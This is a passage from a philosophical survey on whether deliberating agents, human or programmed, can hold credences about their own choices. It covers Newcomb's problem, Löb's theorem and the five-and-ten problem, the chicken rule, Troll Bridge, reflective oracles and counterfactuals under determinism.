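Levi answers that this agent is choosing only whether to buy the ticket, not whether to do A or B. In his set-up, the offer gives her four options: A with the ticket, A without it, B with the ticket and B without it. To treat "A with the ticket" as an option, she has to be certain that she would carry it out if she chose it. An agent with Rabinowicz's doubt lacks that certainty, so she is treating her act as an event to forecast.

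Levi seems right about which choice the agent faces, but this doesn't show that she lacks an act credence. Rabinowicz concludes that the link between probabilities and betting rates is looser than it first appears. James Joyce, a defender of causal decision theory quoted by Liu and Price, says that act credences are hard to measure with bets but that this doesn't make them incoherent. Water still has a temperature even if the thermometer heats it and so gives a false reading. Followers of Ramsey can reply that a credence just is a disposition to bet, so there is no separate credence that the bets could fail to measure. The betting argument therefore supports the no-probability version only for those who accept this definition.

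### What act credences could be for

Spohn and Levi also argue that act credences would be useless in deliberation. To compare A with B, an agent needs to know how good the results of each act would be, not how likely she is to do either.

Joyce partly agrees. He thinks it is always a fallacy to reason from "I am likely to do A" to "I should do A". But he needs credences about one's own acts to explain how a decision comes about. In his model, an agent's confidence that she will decide on A rises as A comes to look better than the alternatives and falls as it comes to look worse. When she becomes certain, she has decided. She can hold this belief without prior evidence because holding it makes it true.

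Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, goes further. He suggests many theoretical roles for act credences, and argues that doing without them would damage the foundations of probability theory, including the usual definition of conditional probability and the rule for updating on evidence. *Heart of DARCness* (Liu and Price 2019) takes an example from him in which he is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can't have a credence about where he will go, he can't have one about whether she will worry either. He also argues that it would be odd if onlookers could assign a probability to his choice when he couldn't, since he usually has better evidence about it than they do.

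Some versions of Newcomb's problem specify how likely the agent is to one-box given that the predictor expects it. She also needs a probability for each prediction to work out how likely the box is to be full given that she one-boxes, and together these figures fix a probability for each of her choices. Levi concludes that such a version isn't a proper decision problem. This is a serious drawback of his view, although he can avoid it when the story directly gives the probability of a full box for each choice.

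Brian Skyrms's model of deliberation, as Huttegger presents it, gives a larger role to an agent's credences about her own acts. An agent who follows evidential decision theory starts with some credence that she will take both boxes, then repeatedly raises her credence in whichever act looks better. Let x be the probability that the opaque box is full given that she one-boxes, and y the probability that it is full given that she two-boxes.

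- One-boxing: 1,000,000x
- Two-boxing: 1,000,000y + 1,000

The two acts are equally good when x − y = 0.001. Skyrms assumes that this difference shrinks towards zero as the agent approaches certainty about what she will do, because by then she has already learned from her own state of mind what she would have learned from the act. If she starts out undecided, the difference is large, so she moves towards one-boxing until it falls to 0.001 and stops just short of certainty. If she starts out almost certain that she will two-box, the difference is already below 0.001, so she becomes certain that she will two-box.

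In this model, two agents with the same theory and payoffs can therefore choose differently because they began with different predictions. If the model describes rational deliberation, the no-use version is false. The agent doesn't quite commit Joyce's fallacy, because she uses her credence as evidence about the box and not as a reason in itself. Still, it is hard to see why an early hunch that she would two-box should make two-boxing the right choice, and a defender of the no-use version could fairly count this against the model.

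### Predictions about hard resolutions

In *Deliberation and prediction*, Vavova thinks the debate has paid too little attention to acts that are hard to carry out. With an easy act, such as ordering wine, predicting one's choice hardly matters. Her main case, taken from Berislav Marušić, is someone who is thinking of running a marathon but has kept only 30% of her past exercise resolutions. Believing that she will stick to her training goes against her evidence, but if she accepts that she will probably give up, it is unclear how she can sincerely resolve to run.

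Vavova compares this with a second runner who always keeps her resolutions but has a 30% chance of getting a place through a lottery. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both runners. But the first runner can decide to keep training, while the second can't decide to win the lottery. Vavova argues that if the first runner treats her 30% chance as though it depended on a lottery, she makes a mistake about what is up to her that may cause her to fail.

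The first runner shouldn't ignore the figure either. A smoker who ignores how often people fail to quit may try to quit without support during a stressful month. Vavova therefore argues that deliberation "complicates" prediction. On this view, agents can have credences about their own acts, but those credences play a different role in deliberation than in forecasting. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) also finds no good argument for a complete ban on using self-prediction in deliberation.

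Vavova is less definite about what this different role is. She suggests that the runner can know her chance of success is 30% and still be more confident than that, because the outcome is up to her. This would break a widely accepted principle that credences should match known chances. Alternatively, she suggests treating the runner's record as weaker evidence than the lottery odds. Neither suggestion is convincing as it stands, because all of the runner's past resolutions were up to her too, and she still abandoned 70% of them. The smoker's case is stronger because it shows that an agent can use a prediction of failure to choose a better plan, even though the prediction doesn't settle whether she should quit smoking.

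### Two ways of knowing what one will do

Liu and Price think much of the dispute is about words. In *Heart of DARCness* they imagine a detective, Marple, who was 75% confident at lunchtime that the butler did it, but has since found new evidence and is still thinking it over. She has a credence of 75% if "credence" covers the old figure she still remembers, but for now she has none if it covers only what she is prepared to rely on. Anyone who takes time to update has such gaps, so Liu and Price are not alarmed by the gaps that worry Hájek.

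"Deliberation" is also ambiguous. It can mean the whole process of reaching a decision, which may take several steps, or the revision of one's intentions at a single step. Joyce holds that an agent has act credences throughout the process, because he counts a half-formed intention as a kind of belief. Ramsey put intentions and beliefs in separate categories. Liu and Price argue that Joyce and Ramsey otherwise agree, since Joyce also holds that an agent may ignore evidence about what she is likely to do while she is deliberating.

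Joyce argues that she may ignore it because her belief makes itself true, but they don't think this fully explains why. If a coin had "The result is heads" written on one face and "The result is tails" on the other, the sentence that landed face up would be true because it landed that way, and people could still estimate the result in advance.

Liu and Price's own explanation comes from Richard Moran's work on self-knowledge. If someone asks me whether I believe it is raining, I look out of the window rather than examine my mind. Moran calls this transparency, because I look through the question about my belief to a question about the weather. He thinks the same happens with action, where I ordinarily answer "What am I going to do?" by considering what I have most reason to do. I could also answer by looking at evidence about myself, as I would for another person, but on this view I set that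 method aside while I deliberate.

Liu and Price give the example of a guest at a bed and breakfast. The owner asks whether he will have toast, and also whether he expects to order toast today. While he is still making up his mind, the second question repeats the first. A phone assistant might predict his order from his habits, but Liu and Price don't count its prediction as his credence because the assistant isn't responsible for the choice. They concede that someone who counts the guest and the phone as one agent will reach a different verdict.

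A case in *Prediction and Decision* (2026) shows that a person can use one of the two methods without the other. A volunteer lets neuroscientists put a chip in her brain, and they tell her they will use it to send her for a walk at lunchtime. She believes them and predicts that she will go, but she hasn't decided to go.

Transparency explains well why a prediction can't replace a decision, but it is less clear that transparency prevents someone from having both at once. Vavova's smoker can look up the failure rate for people like her, apply it to herself and go on deliberating. Liu and Price would say she has briefly stopped deliberating, but this depends on the narrow sense of "deliberation" they recommend.

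### Options as bare labels

Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, starts from a different problem, which is how to describe an agent's options. He is almost sure that he can raise his arms, but gives a little credence to being a brain in a vat. If "I raise my arms" were one of his options, it would score well simply because it rules out his being a brain in a vat, which is no reason to raise his arms.

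Schwarz proposes that an agent chooses among "virtual" propositions, which work as labels and don't describe anything in the world. His example is a robot that moves left by sending a signal L to its motors. The robot's probability function includes a label L* for this signal. The robot might learn from experience that, given L*, it moves left with probability 0.8 and stays where it is with probability 0.2. If it learns that the floor is slippery, it might change both figures to 0.5. When it chooses L*, it becomes certain of L* and sends the signal.

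No ordinary fact about the world entails L* or rules it out. Schwarz suggests that this might explain why people tend to treat their choices as interventions from outside the natural order, though he doesn't claim to have shown that they are right. The proposal also separates prediction from deliberation, which are supposed to compete, because the robot can forecast its movements like any other events while it deliberates about labels.

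For the program that chooses between $5 and $10, the label 5* would be logically consistent with "this program returns 10". Virtual options like 5* allow an agent to deliberate while it has an uncertain forecast of its behaviour, but they don't help if the forecast is certain. Suppose the program is certain that it will return 10, and also that choosing 5* would make it return 5. Any positive probability for 5* would give some probability to its returning 5, so 5* must have probability zero.

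### An agent that knows it is an algorithm

The no-certainty version, like Pereboom's openness condition, lets the $5-or-$10 program deliberate until it has worked out what it returns. The program can even be certain that it will return the more valuable option, as long as it doesn't yet know which one that is. Certainty is similarly harmless in Levi's betting argument, where the agent is certain of her choice because she has already compared her options and ranked A above B.

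A program can also have an act credence before that point. If it knows that one of two unopened envelopes holds $10 and the other $5, it can be 50% confident that it will take the left one. Levi could reply that this is a prediction of a later choice, and he allows such predictions. But a program decides in many steps, so the thesis would then apply only to the last one.

Taken literally, the no-probability version would rule out deliberation by any program that automatically assigns a probability to every sentence it can express, including sentences about its own output, however carefully the program compared payoffs. This seems a good reason to reject the literal reading. Levi's more careful statement doesn't have this consequence.

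Whether a program can forecast a choice while making it depends partly on its design. Liu and Price describe two imaginary machines that decide at random whether to go left or right. One tosses an internal coin and can estimate the result while the coin is in the air. The other has no coin, so it unplugs and tosses its own processor, and can't estimate anything until the processor is plugged back in. A program that runs a forecast alongside its main computation is like the first machine.

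The no-use version allows any program to deliberate, provided the program leaves its act credences out of the comparison. The $5-or-$10 program already does this, because its loop compares only payoffs. For a program that faces a predictor, the no-use version would rule out Skyrms's method of choosing but leave other methods available.

Giving up act credences also removes one source of the 0/0 problem, the division by an act's probability. Ramsey thought that someone can have a degree of belief in q given p without a definite degree of belief in p, and Liu and Price name several later philosophers who also treat conditional probability as basic. On this approach, the program can estimate what it would get if it returned 5 without first assigning a probability to returning 5, though it still needs a basis for that estimate.

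A program that became certain of its output before comparing the payoffs would be in a worse position, because the no-certainty version would require it to stop deliberating then, even if its certainty rested on a mistake.

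## What a program can prove about its own decision

A program could become certain of its output too early either by running a copy of itself or by proving a theorem about its own code without running it. Running a copy never produces an answer. Proof can succeed, but the program may prove something discouraging about taking the $10, take the $5 for that reason, and so make what it proved true.

### Why a program can't simulate itself first

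It may seem that a program can't contain its own source code, because the text would have to be longer than itself. The solution is to use one piece of text twice. Anyone who follows this instruction will write out the whole of it:

> Write the following phrase, then write it again in quotation marks: "Write the following phrase, then write it again in quotation marks:"

A program can rebuild its own code in the same way and then analyse it. The logician Stephen Kleene proved more generally that, for any computation that takes a program's source code as input, some program carries out that computation on its own source code. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) uses Kleene's theorem to construct adversarial programs for its proofs.

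A program can have its own code without knowing the output, and it can't always find the output by running the code. If the $5-or-$10 program starts by running a complete copy of itself on the same input, the copy also starts by running a copy, and so on, so none of them ever reaches the comparison.

Counting steps gives the same result. If the whole run finished after n steps, the copy would need n steps too, since it performs the same computation. But then the whole run would take more than n steps, because it includes the copy's n steps and at least one more to use the result. So the run never finishes.

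Memory further limits an agent that also wants to simulate its surroundings. Demski and Garrabrant point out that their example agent, Emmy, is smaller than the environment she is part of, so she can't store a detailed model of all of it.

These arguments apply only to complete simulations. If the last line of a program is "return 10" and the program is certain to reach that line, a reader can tell that it returns 10 without running the rest.

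### Predictions that the agent can see

Suppose someone else makes the prediction and shows it to the program. This program defeats any predictor that does so:

```
Contrary:  read the prediction
           if the prediction is 10, return 5
           otherwise return 10
```

Contrary returns 5 if the predictor shows 10, and 10 if it shows 5. This is a diagonal argument, the kind Alan Turing used to show that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

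The philosopher Amanda Askell applies the argument to people in *Does deliberation limit prediction?*. In her example, a machine predicts with 99% accuracy what people will do next, as long as they don't see its prediction. Bob is a rebel. When he learns how likely someone thinks he is to do something, he does it if the probability is below 50% and doesn't do it otherwise. Researchers then ask the machine what Bob will do if they show him its answer.

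Askell derives a contradiction from three assumptions:

- Prediction: some process always predicts the outcome of any process accurately.
- Rebellion: some process always does something other than what it has seen predicted.
- Co-implementation: someone can combine the two, so that the rebel receives the predictor's answer.

People give up different assumptions in different puzzles. Turing's result counts against a version of Prediction. Most people conclude that a time traveller who sets out to kill his own grandfather can't succeed, so they deny a version of Rebellion. Askell finds it unsatisfactory to deny Co-implementation, because the machine would then have to break down or print nonsense every time the researchers tried the experiment. She is willing to accept that nobody can always predict agents like Bob, even with full information about them, and she doesn't find this very worrying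 because the prediction affects the behaviour being predicted.

The argument is sound, but it has less to do with deliberation than the title suggests, because Contrary weighs no reasons and still defeats the machine as reliably as Bob does.

Bob's choice is still predictable, although nobody can show him an accurate prediction of it. The machine can predict what he will do if it hides its answer, and it can work out how he would respond to each number it might display. Another machine, whose answer Bob never sees, can even work out which number the researchers will show him and therefore what he will do.

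The same point explains why it matters that box B in Newcomb's problem is opaque. If it were transparent, the agent could see from its contents what had been predicted. She could then prove the predictor wrong by taking both boxes if B held the million and only B if it was empty.

If Bob changed his rule slightly, so that he tossed a fair coin whenever the machine displayed exactly 50%, the machine could display 50% and its prediction would be accurate.

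Askell also mentions a version in which Bob is both the rebel and the prediction machine. She thinks he might then be unable to rebel, if he can't help forming an accurate prediction between deciding to act and acting. A program isn't limited in this way, because its code can include the instruction "work out what you will return, and return something else". But a program with this instruction will either predict its output wrongly or, as with complete simulation, never finish predicting it.

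### An agent that searches for proofs

In 2010 Vladimir Slepnev described an agent that compares its options by proving theorems about them, in an online post called *What a reduction of “could” could look like*. Both the agent and its world are deterministic programs, and the agent can read the code of both. It works as follows:

1. Search through all proofs up to a fixed length in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that is strong enough to describe what programs do.
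2. Collect every theorem of the form "if Agent returns a, the payoff is u".
3. Find the theorem with the highest u and return its a.

Slepnev uses Newcomb's problem as his example. In outline, the world looks like this:

```
World:     put 1,000 in box A
           if Agent returns "both", put 0 in box B
           otherwise put 1,000,000 in box B
           pay out box B, and also box A if Agent returns "both"
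```

Two theorems have short proofs: if Agent returns "both", the payoff is 1,000, and if it returns "one", the payoff is 1,000,000. The agent can prove each by substituting the answer into World's code, without looking at its own code. It then returns "one".

In standard logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false. Since Agent returns "one", it is true that if it returns "both", the payoff is 1,000, but it is also true that if it returns "both", the payoff is a billion. The method works only if the search doesn't find a proof of the second statement.

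It doesn't, as long as everything PA proves is true and the length limit leaves some room to spare. To prove the statement about the billion, PA would have to prove that Agent doesn't return "both". But then "both" would have the highest proven payoff, Agent would return it, and PA would have proved something false.

As a commenter on the post explains, the agent can't use this reasoning to conclude that it won't return "both", because the reasoning assumes that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

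Slepnev concludes that an agent can have complete information about its own code and still consider several actions. This supports the reply to the original argument that says an agent can deliberate among options if it hasn't identified which are impossible. One of the two options is logically impossible, but the agent doesn't prove which one before it acts.

In a world this simple, the agent could get the same answer by replacing every call to Agent in World's code with a fixed action and running the result. Proof search is more useful when the world contains a program that looks different from the agent but provably returns the same action. Soares and Fallenstein describe a version that goes through the outcomes from best to worst and returns the first action that PA proves will lead to the current one. In their Prisoner's Dilemma between identical programs, the search finds no proof that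 either action scores 3. It then proves that cooperating scores 2, so the agent cooperates without having been told where in the world its copy is.

The method fails when the agent uses it to evaluate a different program. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that always returns Low, in a problem where High is worth 3, Med 2 and Low 1. PA easily proves that this program doesn't return Med, so it also proves that if the program returns Med, the outcome is worth 3. If the search checks Med before High, it identifies Med as the program's best option. Slepnev accepts that his agent can't reason about other agents in this way.

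A proof-searching agent can also suffer from being able to predict others. In a game of Slepnev's that Soares and Fallenstein discuss, a person and a proof-searching agent each write down a number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets their own number in dollars. Otherwise, both get nothing. The person knows the agent will predict her, so she writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1.

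Slepnev's agent could run on an ordinary computer, but it would be far too slow to be useful. The version in Soares and Fallenstein couldn't, because it has to determine whether a proof of any length exists. They offer it as a definition of the best choice, not as a practical method.

### The five-and-ten problem

A proof-searching program of the kind Demski and Garrabrant discuss faces the choice between the two bills. It takes the $10 by default and switches to the $5 only if it can prove that the $5 pays more.

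```
Agent:     search, up to the length limit, for a proof that
               "if Agent returns 5, the payoff is x, and
                if Agent returns 10, the payoff is y",
               with x greater than y
           if the search finds one, return 5
           otherwise return 10
```

Universe still pays out whatever Agent returns. This looks safe, since returning 5 doesn't pay more than returning 10. But let P be the statement "If Agent returns 5, the payoff is 5, and if Agent returns 10, the payoff is 0."

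Suppose the search finds a proof of P. Agent then returns 5 and gets 5, so the first half of P is true. Agent doesn't return 10, so the second half is also true, because an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. P would therefore be true if Agent proved it.

This shows only that a proof of P would not lead to a contradiction. A theorem Martin Löb published in 1955 shows that the proof exists. The theorem is that, for any statement φ, PA proves φ whenever it proves "if PA proves φ, then φ".

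*Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that the condition in Löb's theorem concerns what PA can prove about itself, not what we believe about PA from outside. We may be confident that whatever PA proves is true, but PA can prove "if PA proves φ, then φ" only when it can already prove φ. When φ is a contradiction, this means that PA can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

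The proof of Löb's theorem uses the same kind of self-reference as a program that contains its own code. Let L be a statement that PA proves equivalent to "if PA proves L, then φ".

1. Suppose PA proves L. PA can check that proof, so it also proves "PA proves L". From these two statements it derives φ.
2. PA can carry out the reasoning in step 1 itself. So it proves "if PA proves L, then PA proves φ".
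3. By assumption, PA proves "if PA proves φ, then φ". Joining this to step 2, it proves "if PA proves L, then φ".
4. The statement at the end of step 3 is equivalent to L, so PA proves L. By step 1, it also proves φ.

In the five-and-ten problem, P takes the place of φ. PA can prove from Agent's code that Agent returns 5 if it finds a proof of P. PA therefore proves "if PA proves P, then P", and by Löb's theorem it proves P. Agent finds the proof and takes the $5. PA hasn't proved anything false, and Agent has followed its instructions correctly.

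Agent searches only up to a length limit, so the argument strictly needs a version of Löb's theorem for limited searches. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) gives one, based on work by Andrew Critch. When the limit is high enough, a proof of P fits within it, so a longer search doesn't protect Agent. With a very low limit, Agent would miss the proof and take the $10.

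The same kind of circularity can help an agent. *Math for AI safety* describes FairBot, a program that cooperates in a Prisoner's Dilemma if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. When two FairBots play each other, each one's cooperation depends on proving the other's. If PA proved that both cooperate, both would cooperate, so by Löb's theorem PA does prove it, and they cooperate. FairBot also never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it, provided PA proves only truths about what programs return. Löb's theorem makes certain self-fulfilling statements provable. This isn't a flaw in an agent's logic, but it causes trouble when the agent is designed so that a harmful statement is self-fulfilling.

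Slepnev's agent takes the $10 in this problem. It easily proves that returning 10 pays 10, so it would take the $5 only if it had proved that returning 5 pays at least 10. But it would then get 5, so PA would have proved something false. The cautious program goes wrong because it acts on any proof that favours the $5, even though it could also prove that the $10 pays 10. Slepnev's agent depends on finding the proof that the $10 pays 10, which might be too long to find in a more complicated world.

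A commenter on Slepnev's post shows that agents which use probabilities can make the same mistake without Löb's theorem. Suppose act 1 yields 1,000 and act 2 yields 5. The agent's probability function assigns 99% to both "if I do act 1, I get 1" and "if I do act 2, I get 5". The agent does act 2, and both statements turn out to be true. Checking whether the statements the function favoured were true would therefore reveal nothing wrong with it.

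### The chicken rule

One remedy is to have the program look, before it compares payoffs, for a proof that it won't take one of its options. If it finds such a proof, it immediately takes that option. This is called the chicken rule, after the game in which two drivers head towards each other to see who will swerve.

Suppose the cautious program follows this rule. Universe pays 10 whenever Agent returns 10, so P implies that Agent doesn't return 10. A few more steps would therefore turn a proof of P into a proof that Agent won't return 10. As long as the search for such proofs has a slightly higher length limit, Agent would find that second proof and return 10, which would make P false. PA can no longer show that P would be true if PA proved it, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

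The rule works because, if PA is consistent, the program never has to apply it. For example, a program at the edge of a cliff will never prove that it won't jump and then have to jump. If PA proved that the program doesn't jump, the program would jump. PA can verify the result of any computation that finishes, so it would also prove that the program jumps, which would make PA inconsistent.

The chicken rule uses the diagonal argument as a safeguard. Just as Contrary prevents anyone from showing it an accurate prediction, a program with the chicken rule prevents itself from finding a proof that it won't take an option. The program therefore meets the condition that a deliberating agent must not be certain that it won't take a given option, at least as far as proofs are concerned. Slepnev's agent behaves in much the same way without a separate rule. If it proved that it wouldn't take an option,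 it could prove any payoff for that option, and so would take it.

Another commenter on Slepnev's post suggests instead leaving the rule that connects proofs to actions out of the theory the agent reasons with. PA then couldn't show that a proof of P leads Agent to return 5. But the rule is hard to leave out if the agent can read its own code, because the code contains the rule.

The online essay *Troll Bridge*, by Abram Demski, lists versions of the chicken rule for agents that use probabilities. In one, the agent takes any option it gives probability zero, which also prevents the 0/0 problem. In another, it takes any option whose probability falls below a small threshold. In a third, it occasionally tries options at random, as many learning programs do. Demski sees these as closely related because each prevents the agent from neglecting an option completely.

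Soares and Fallenstein illustrate a weakness of random trials with an agent that takes its best option only if cosmic rays hit its circuits. The agent knows this, so it treats taking the best option as evidence that its hardware is damaged. If it were damaged, it would pay a lot to have itself reset, so it may conclude that the best option is a bad one. Giving an option a small positive probability makes the calculation possible, but the result may reflect the unusual circumstances in which the agent would take that option.

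### The Troll Bridge problem

Demski's essay describes a case in which the chicken rule itself leads to a bad proof. He credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a stream. Wading is worth 0 and taking the bridge is worth 10. But if the agent crosses the bridge for a bad reason, a troll will blow it up, and the payoff is −10.

In the simplest version, the troll blows up the bridge if and only if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. The agent takes the route with the highest proven payoff and wades if there is a tie. PA can reason about this agent as follows:

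1. Suppose PA proves that crossing leads to −10.
2. Suppose the agent crosses anyway. It can easily prove that wading is worth 0, so it crosses only if PA has also proved that crossing leads to 10.
3. PA has then proved two different payoffs for crossing, which means it has proved that the agent doesn't cross. Since the agent does cross, and PA can verify this, PA is inconsistent.
4. So the troll blows up the bridge, and crossing does lead to −10.

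Steps 1 to 4 show that if PA proves crossing leads to −10, then crossing leads to −10. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing leads to −10, so the agent wades.

Demski objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would explode, since the agent reasons as though crossing would make arithmetic inconsistent. He doesn't object to the agent's wading, because the bridge's safety depends on PA's consistency, and the agent can't prove that PA is consistent or, therefore, that crossing is safe.

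The problem is worse for an agent that weighs probabilities. Demski gives this agent a chicken rule: if it assigns zero probability to crossing, it crosses, and if it assigns zero probability to not crossing, it doesn't cross. Otherwise it takes the option with the higher expected payoff. The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. If the agent could prove that crossing leads to −10, it would never cross for the payoff, only because of the chicken rule, and the troll would then blow up the bridge. So Löb's theorem applies again, and the agent becomes certain that crossing is bad.

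The size of the loss makes no difference. Demski notes that the agent would still refuse to cross if the explosion meant a loss of only 0.000001 and a safe crossing were worth 10. This is a mistake, since the agent should see at most a small risk and take it. He also states, without proving it, that one kind of learning agent may cross safely for a long time and then stop when it finds the proof.

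A commenter thinks the reasoning in the simple version is sensible. On this view, if the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea. Such a proof amounts to proving its own consistency, which only an inconsistent agent can do, so it shouldn't cross. Demski replies with an example from chess. A player considering a move shouldn't assume that she would make it only if she were insane, and that she would therefore play the rest of the game badly. She has to work out where the move leads before she can tell whether it would be insane.

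This reply seems right, and it also applies to the $10 bill. In both problems, the agent evaluates an option by inferring what must have gone wrong for it to take that option. The chicken rule stops this in the five-and-ten problem by preventing the agent from proving that it won't take the $10. The rule doesn't help at the bridge, where the troll punishes the agent for using it.

The troll is arguably unfair because, unlike Newcomb's predictor, it responds to how the agent reached its decision. That is a reason not to blame an agent for failing to get the 10, but it doesn't justify the agent's certainty that the bridge would explode.

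Demski sees no easy solution, because the chicken rule protects agents from misleading proofs like the one about the $10 but leaves them open to Troll Bridge. He considers such proofs much more common than cases like Troll Bridge. He suggests that a full account of what would happen if a program returned something else might solve both problems, but also that Troll Bridge may be too hard. Until someone has such an account, the rule is probably worth keeping, because the five-and-ten problem requires only a choice between two bills, while Troll Bridge requires someone who inspects the agent's reasons.

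### Agents that forecast their own actions

Some recent work gives agents probabilities for their own actions instead of proofs. The diagonal argument is an obstacle here too, because a program can look up its own probability of returning 10 and then do whatever is less likely. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, handle this with a reflective oracle, which Benja Fallenstein and colleagues introduced in 2015.

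A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions such as "is the probability that this program returns 10 greater than ½?" The program may consult the same oracle. If the probability is exactly ½, the oracle may answer at random. Suppose that Contrary queries the oracle with this question about itself, then returns 5 if the answer is yes and 10 if it is no. Neither answer can be given every time, because Contrary would never return 10 if the answer were always "yes" and would always return 10 if it were always "no". But if the oracle answers "yes" half the time, Contrary returns 10 with probability ½, which is the case where the oracle is allowed to answer at random. This is the same solution as Bob's coin, and it gives up determinism, because Contrary's code and input no longer determine a single output.

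No ordinary program can do everything a reflective oracle does. But Wyeth and colleagues show that their results are limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce approximations that converge on the right answer, although nobody can tell how close they are at any stage. Using a reflective oracle, they construct an agent that predicts its own behaviour and has consistent beliefs about its own policy.

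Consistency is hard to achieve because an agent's best policy depends on which policies it considers possible. If its best policy isn't among them, adding it may change the agent's beliefs, which may then make another policy best. A set of policies that includes the agent's actual policy has what game theorists call a grain of truth.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) goes further by having the agent treat itself as part of the world it predicts. The agent has beliefs about "universes", each of which specifies both how the agent acts and how its surroundings respond. It updates these beliefs on its own actions as well as on what it observes, so its actions can be evidence about other things, such as what a copy of it will do.

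Two conditions matter for the results. The first, a "grain of uncertainty", requires the agent to assign every action a positive probability in every situation, which avoids the 0/0 problem. This is easy to satisfy, because the agent's list of universes only needs to include one in which everything happens at random. The second, a "grain of truth", requires the agent to assign positive probability to the actual universe, including the agent itself.

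Meulemans and colleagues prove that if the agent has a grain of truth, its predictions of its observations and actions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. They also construct lists of universes that have the required property, using reflective oracles and an alternative of their own. An agent can therefore learn to predict itself accurately while it continues to choose, at least in this idealised setting.

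The agent doesn't need its forecast of its own actions to make the present choice. In one design, it ignores the forecast and calculates what would follow from each option. In another, it compares all its present options and uses the forecast only to estimate what it will do afterwards. Both designs are compatible with the view that an agent's credences about its own acts are useless for the choice it is making now.

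Meulemans and colleagues describe their agents as acting "as if their actions decide which universe they live in". If every universe on the list is deterministic, considering an action means setting aside all the universes in which the agent doesn't take it. The agent then picks the action that leaves it with the best universes. This resembles the view that deliberation is discovery, except that the agent discovers which universe it is in by comparing its options.

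The convergence theorem applies to what the agent does and observes, so it doesn't guarantee that the agent is right about the options it passes up. An agent might always take the $5 because it believes that if it takes the $10, it will receive nothing. Its predictions that it will take the $5 and receive $5 would always be correct, and since it never takes the $10, it would never observe anything that corrected its belief.

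## What "if I chose otherwise" means for a deterministic agent

Suppose an agent never takes the $10 because it believes it would receive nothing if it did. This belief is mistaken, but it is about something that never happens. To call it false, we have to say what would happen if the agent took the $10, which is hard to do for a deterministic agent. If the past and the laws of nature determine a choice, then a different choice requires a different past or different laws. If the choice is the output of a fixed algorithm, a different choice requires a different mathematical fact or a different algorithm. Philosophers have written more about the physical version of this problem, and some of their answers carry over to the logical version.

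### Comparing options when one of them can't happen

On his blog, the philosopher Alexander Pruss argues that causal decision theory makes no sense for someone who is sure that determinism is true. He imagines Fred, who cares only about your interests and knows everything except what you will choose and what your choice will cause. Ideally, you would make the choice that Fred would be most pleased to hear about. Let K be everything Fred knows, and let V be how well things go for you. To compare acts A and B, Fred compares two expected values:

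- E[V | A and K]
- E[V | B and K]

You don't know K, so you usually have to estimate which is larger. In Newcomb's problem you can tell without an estimate, because whatever Fred knows about the opaque box, he would be more pleased to hear that you took both boxes than just that one.

Under determinism, K includes a past and laws that together settle what you will do. If they settle that you will do A, then "B and K" is impossible, and the second of Fred's two expected values is undefined because it is conditional on something impossible. You can avoid the earlier 0/0 problem by staying uncertain about your choice, but this value is undefined however uncertain you are.

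Solomon makes a related argument in *Causal decision theory's predetermination problem*. The reasoning that justifies two-boxing also assigns positive probability to some combinations of an act and a state that can't occur together. No sensible utility can be assigned to such a combination, so any expected utility that includes one is undefined.

Pruss concludes that in a deterministic world, only people who are wrong about the basic structure of reality could choose rationally. Since he thinks we can choose rationally without being wrong about that, he infers that determinism is false.

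That inference depends on describing the world in as much detail as Fred does. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella can use the states "rain" and "no rain", which are both compatible with either choice. Pruss could answer that this person's estimates are still supposed to approximate Fred's numbers. A causal decision theorist who accepts this must interpret "if you did B" in a way that doesn't hold both the actual past and the actual laws fixed.

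David Lewis gave the best-known account of counterfactuals. To evaluate "if she had pressed the button, the washing would be done", we consider the possible worlds most similar to ours in which she presses it. Those worlds match ours until shortly before she presses the button. Then something happens that our laws of nature forbid, perhaps one extra neuron fires, and afterwards everything follows our laws again. Lewis called this violation a small miracle. Pruss explicitly excludes miracles from his argument, but if we allow them, both of Fred's numbers exist.

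### A bet on the past

Arif Ahmed uses the small miracle in a betting case against causal decision theory. In his manuscript *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Suzie believes in determinism but thinks decision theory should guide her choices. Billy offers her two bets on a proposition P and insists that she take one.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | +$10 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 | +$1 | −$10 |

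P is the proposition that the past state of the world was such as to cause Suzie to take Bet 2. She can't affect the past, so under CDT the probability p that P is true must be the same for both bets.

- Bet 1: 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1
- Bet 2: p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10

Bet 1's expected payoff is $9 higher than Bet 2's for every value of p. But if Suzie takes Bet 1, the past didn't cause her to take Bet 2, so P is false and she loses $1. If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. CDT therefore recommends a bet she is certain to lose over one she is certain to win, and Ahmed concludes that CDT is false.

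Schwarz questions whether P is outside the agent's control. In his blog post *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, he points out that P, in this simple wording, implies that she will take Bet 2, so she could perhaps make P false by taking Bet 1.

Ahmed's exact wording is meant to prevent this. Suzie takes Bet 1 by raising her hand and Bet 2 by lowering it. P is the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the laws of the actual world, determines that she lowers her hand. Suppose P is true, and imagine that a small miracle just before she moves makes her raise her hand instead. The miracle leaves the state of the world on that Christmas Day unchanged, and P refers to the actual laws even when we evaluate it in the imagined world. P is therefore still true there, and Suzie wins $10, but only because something happened that our laws forbid.

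Betting with Billy differs from Newcomb's problem because nobody who obeys the actual laws ever wins $10 from him. Two-boxing also usually goes with less money, but a predictor who is right 99% of the time sometimes fills the box for someone who takes both.

### Outcomes that are not worth trying for

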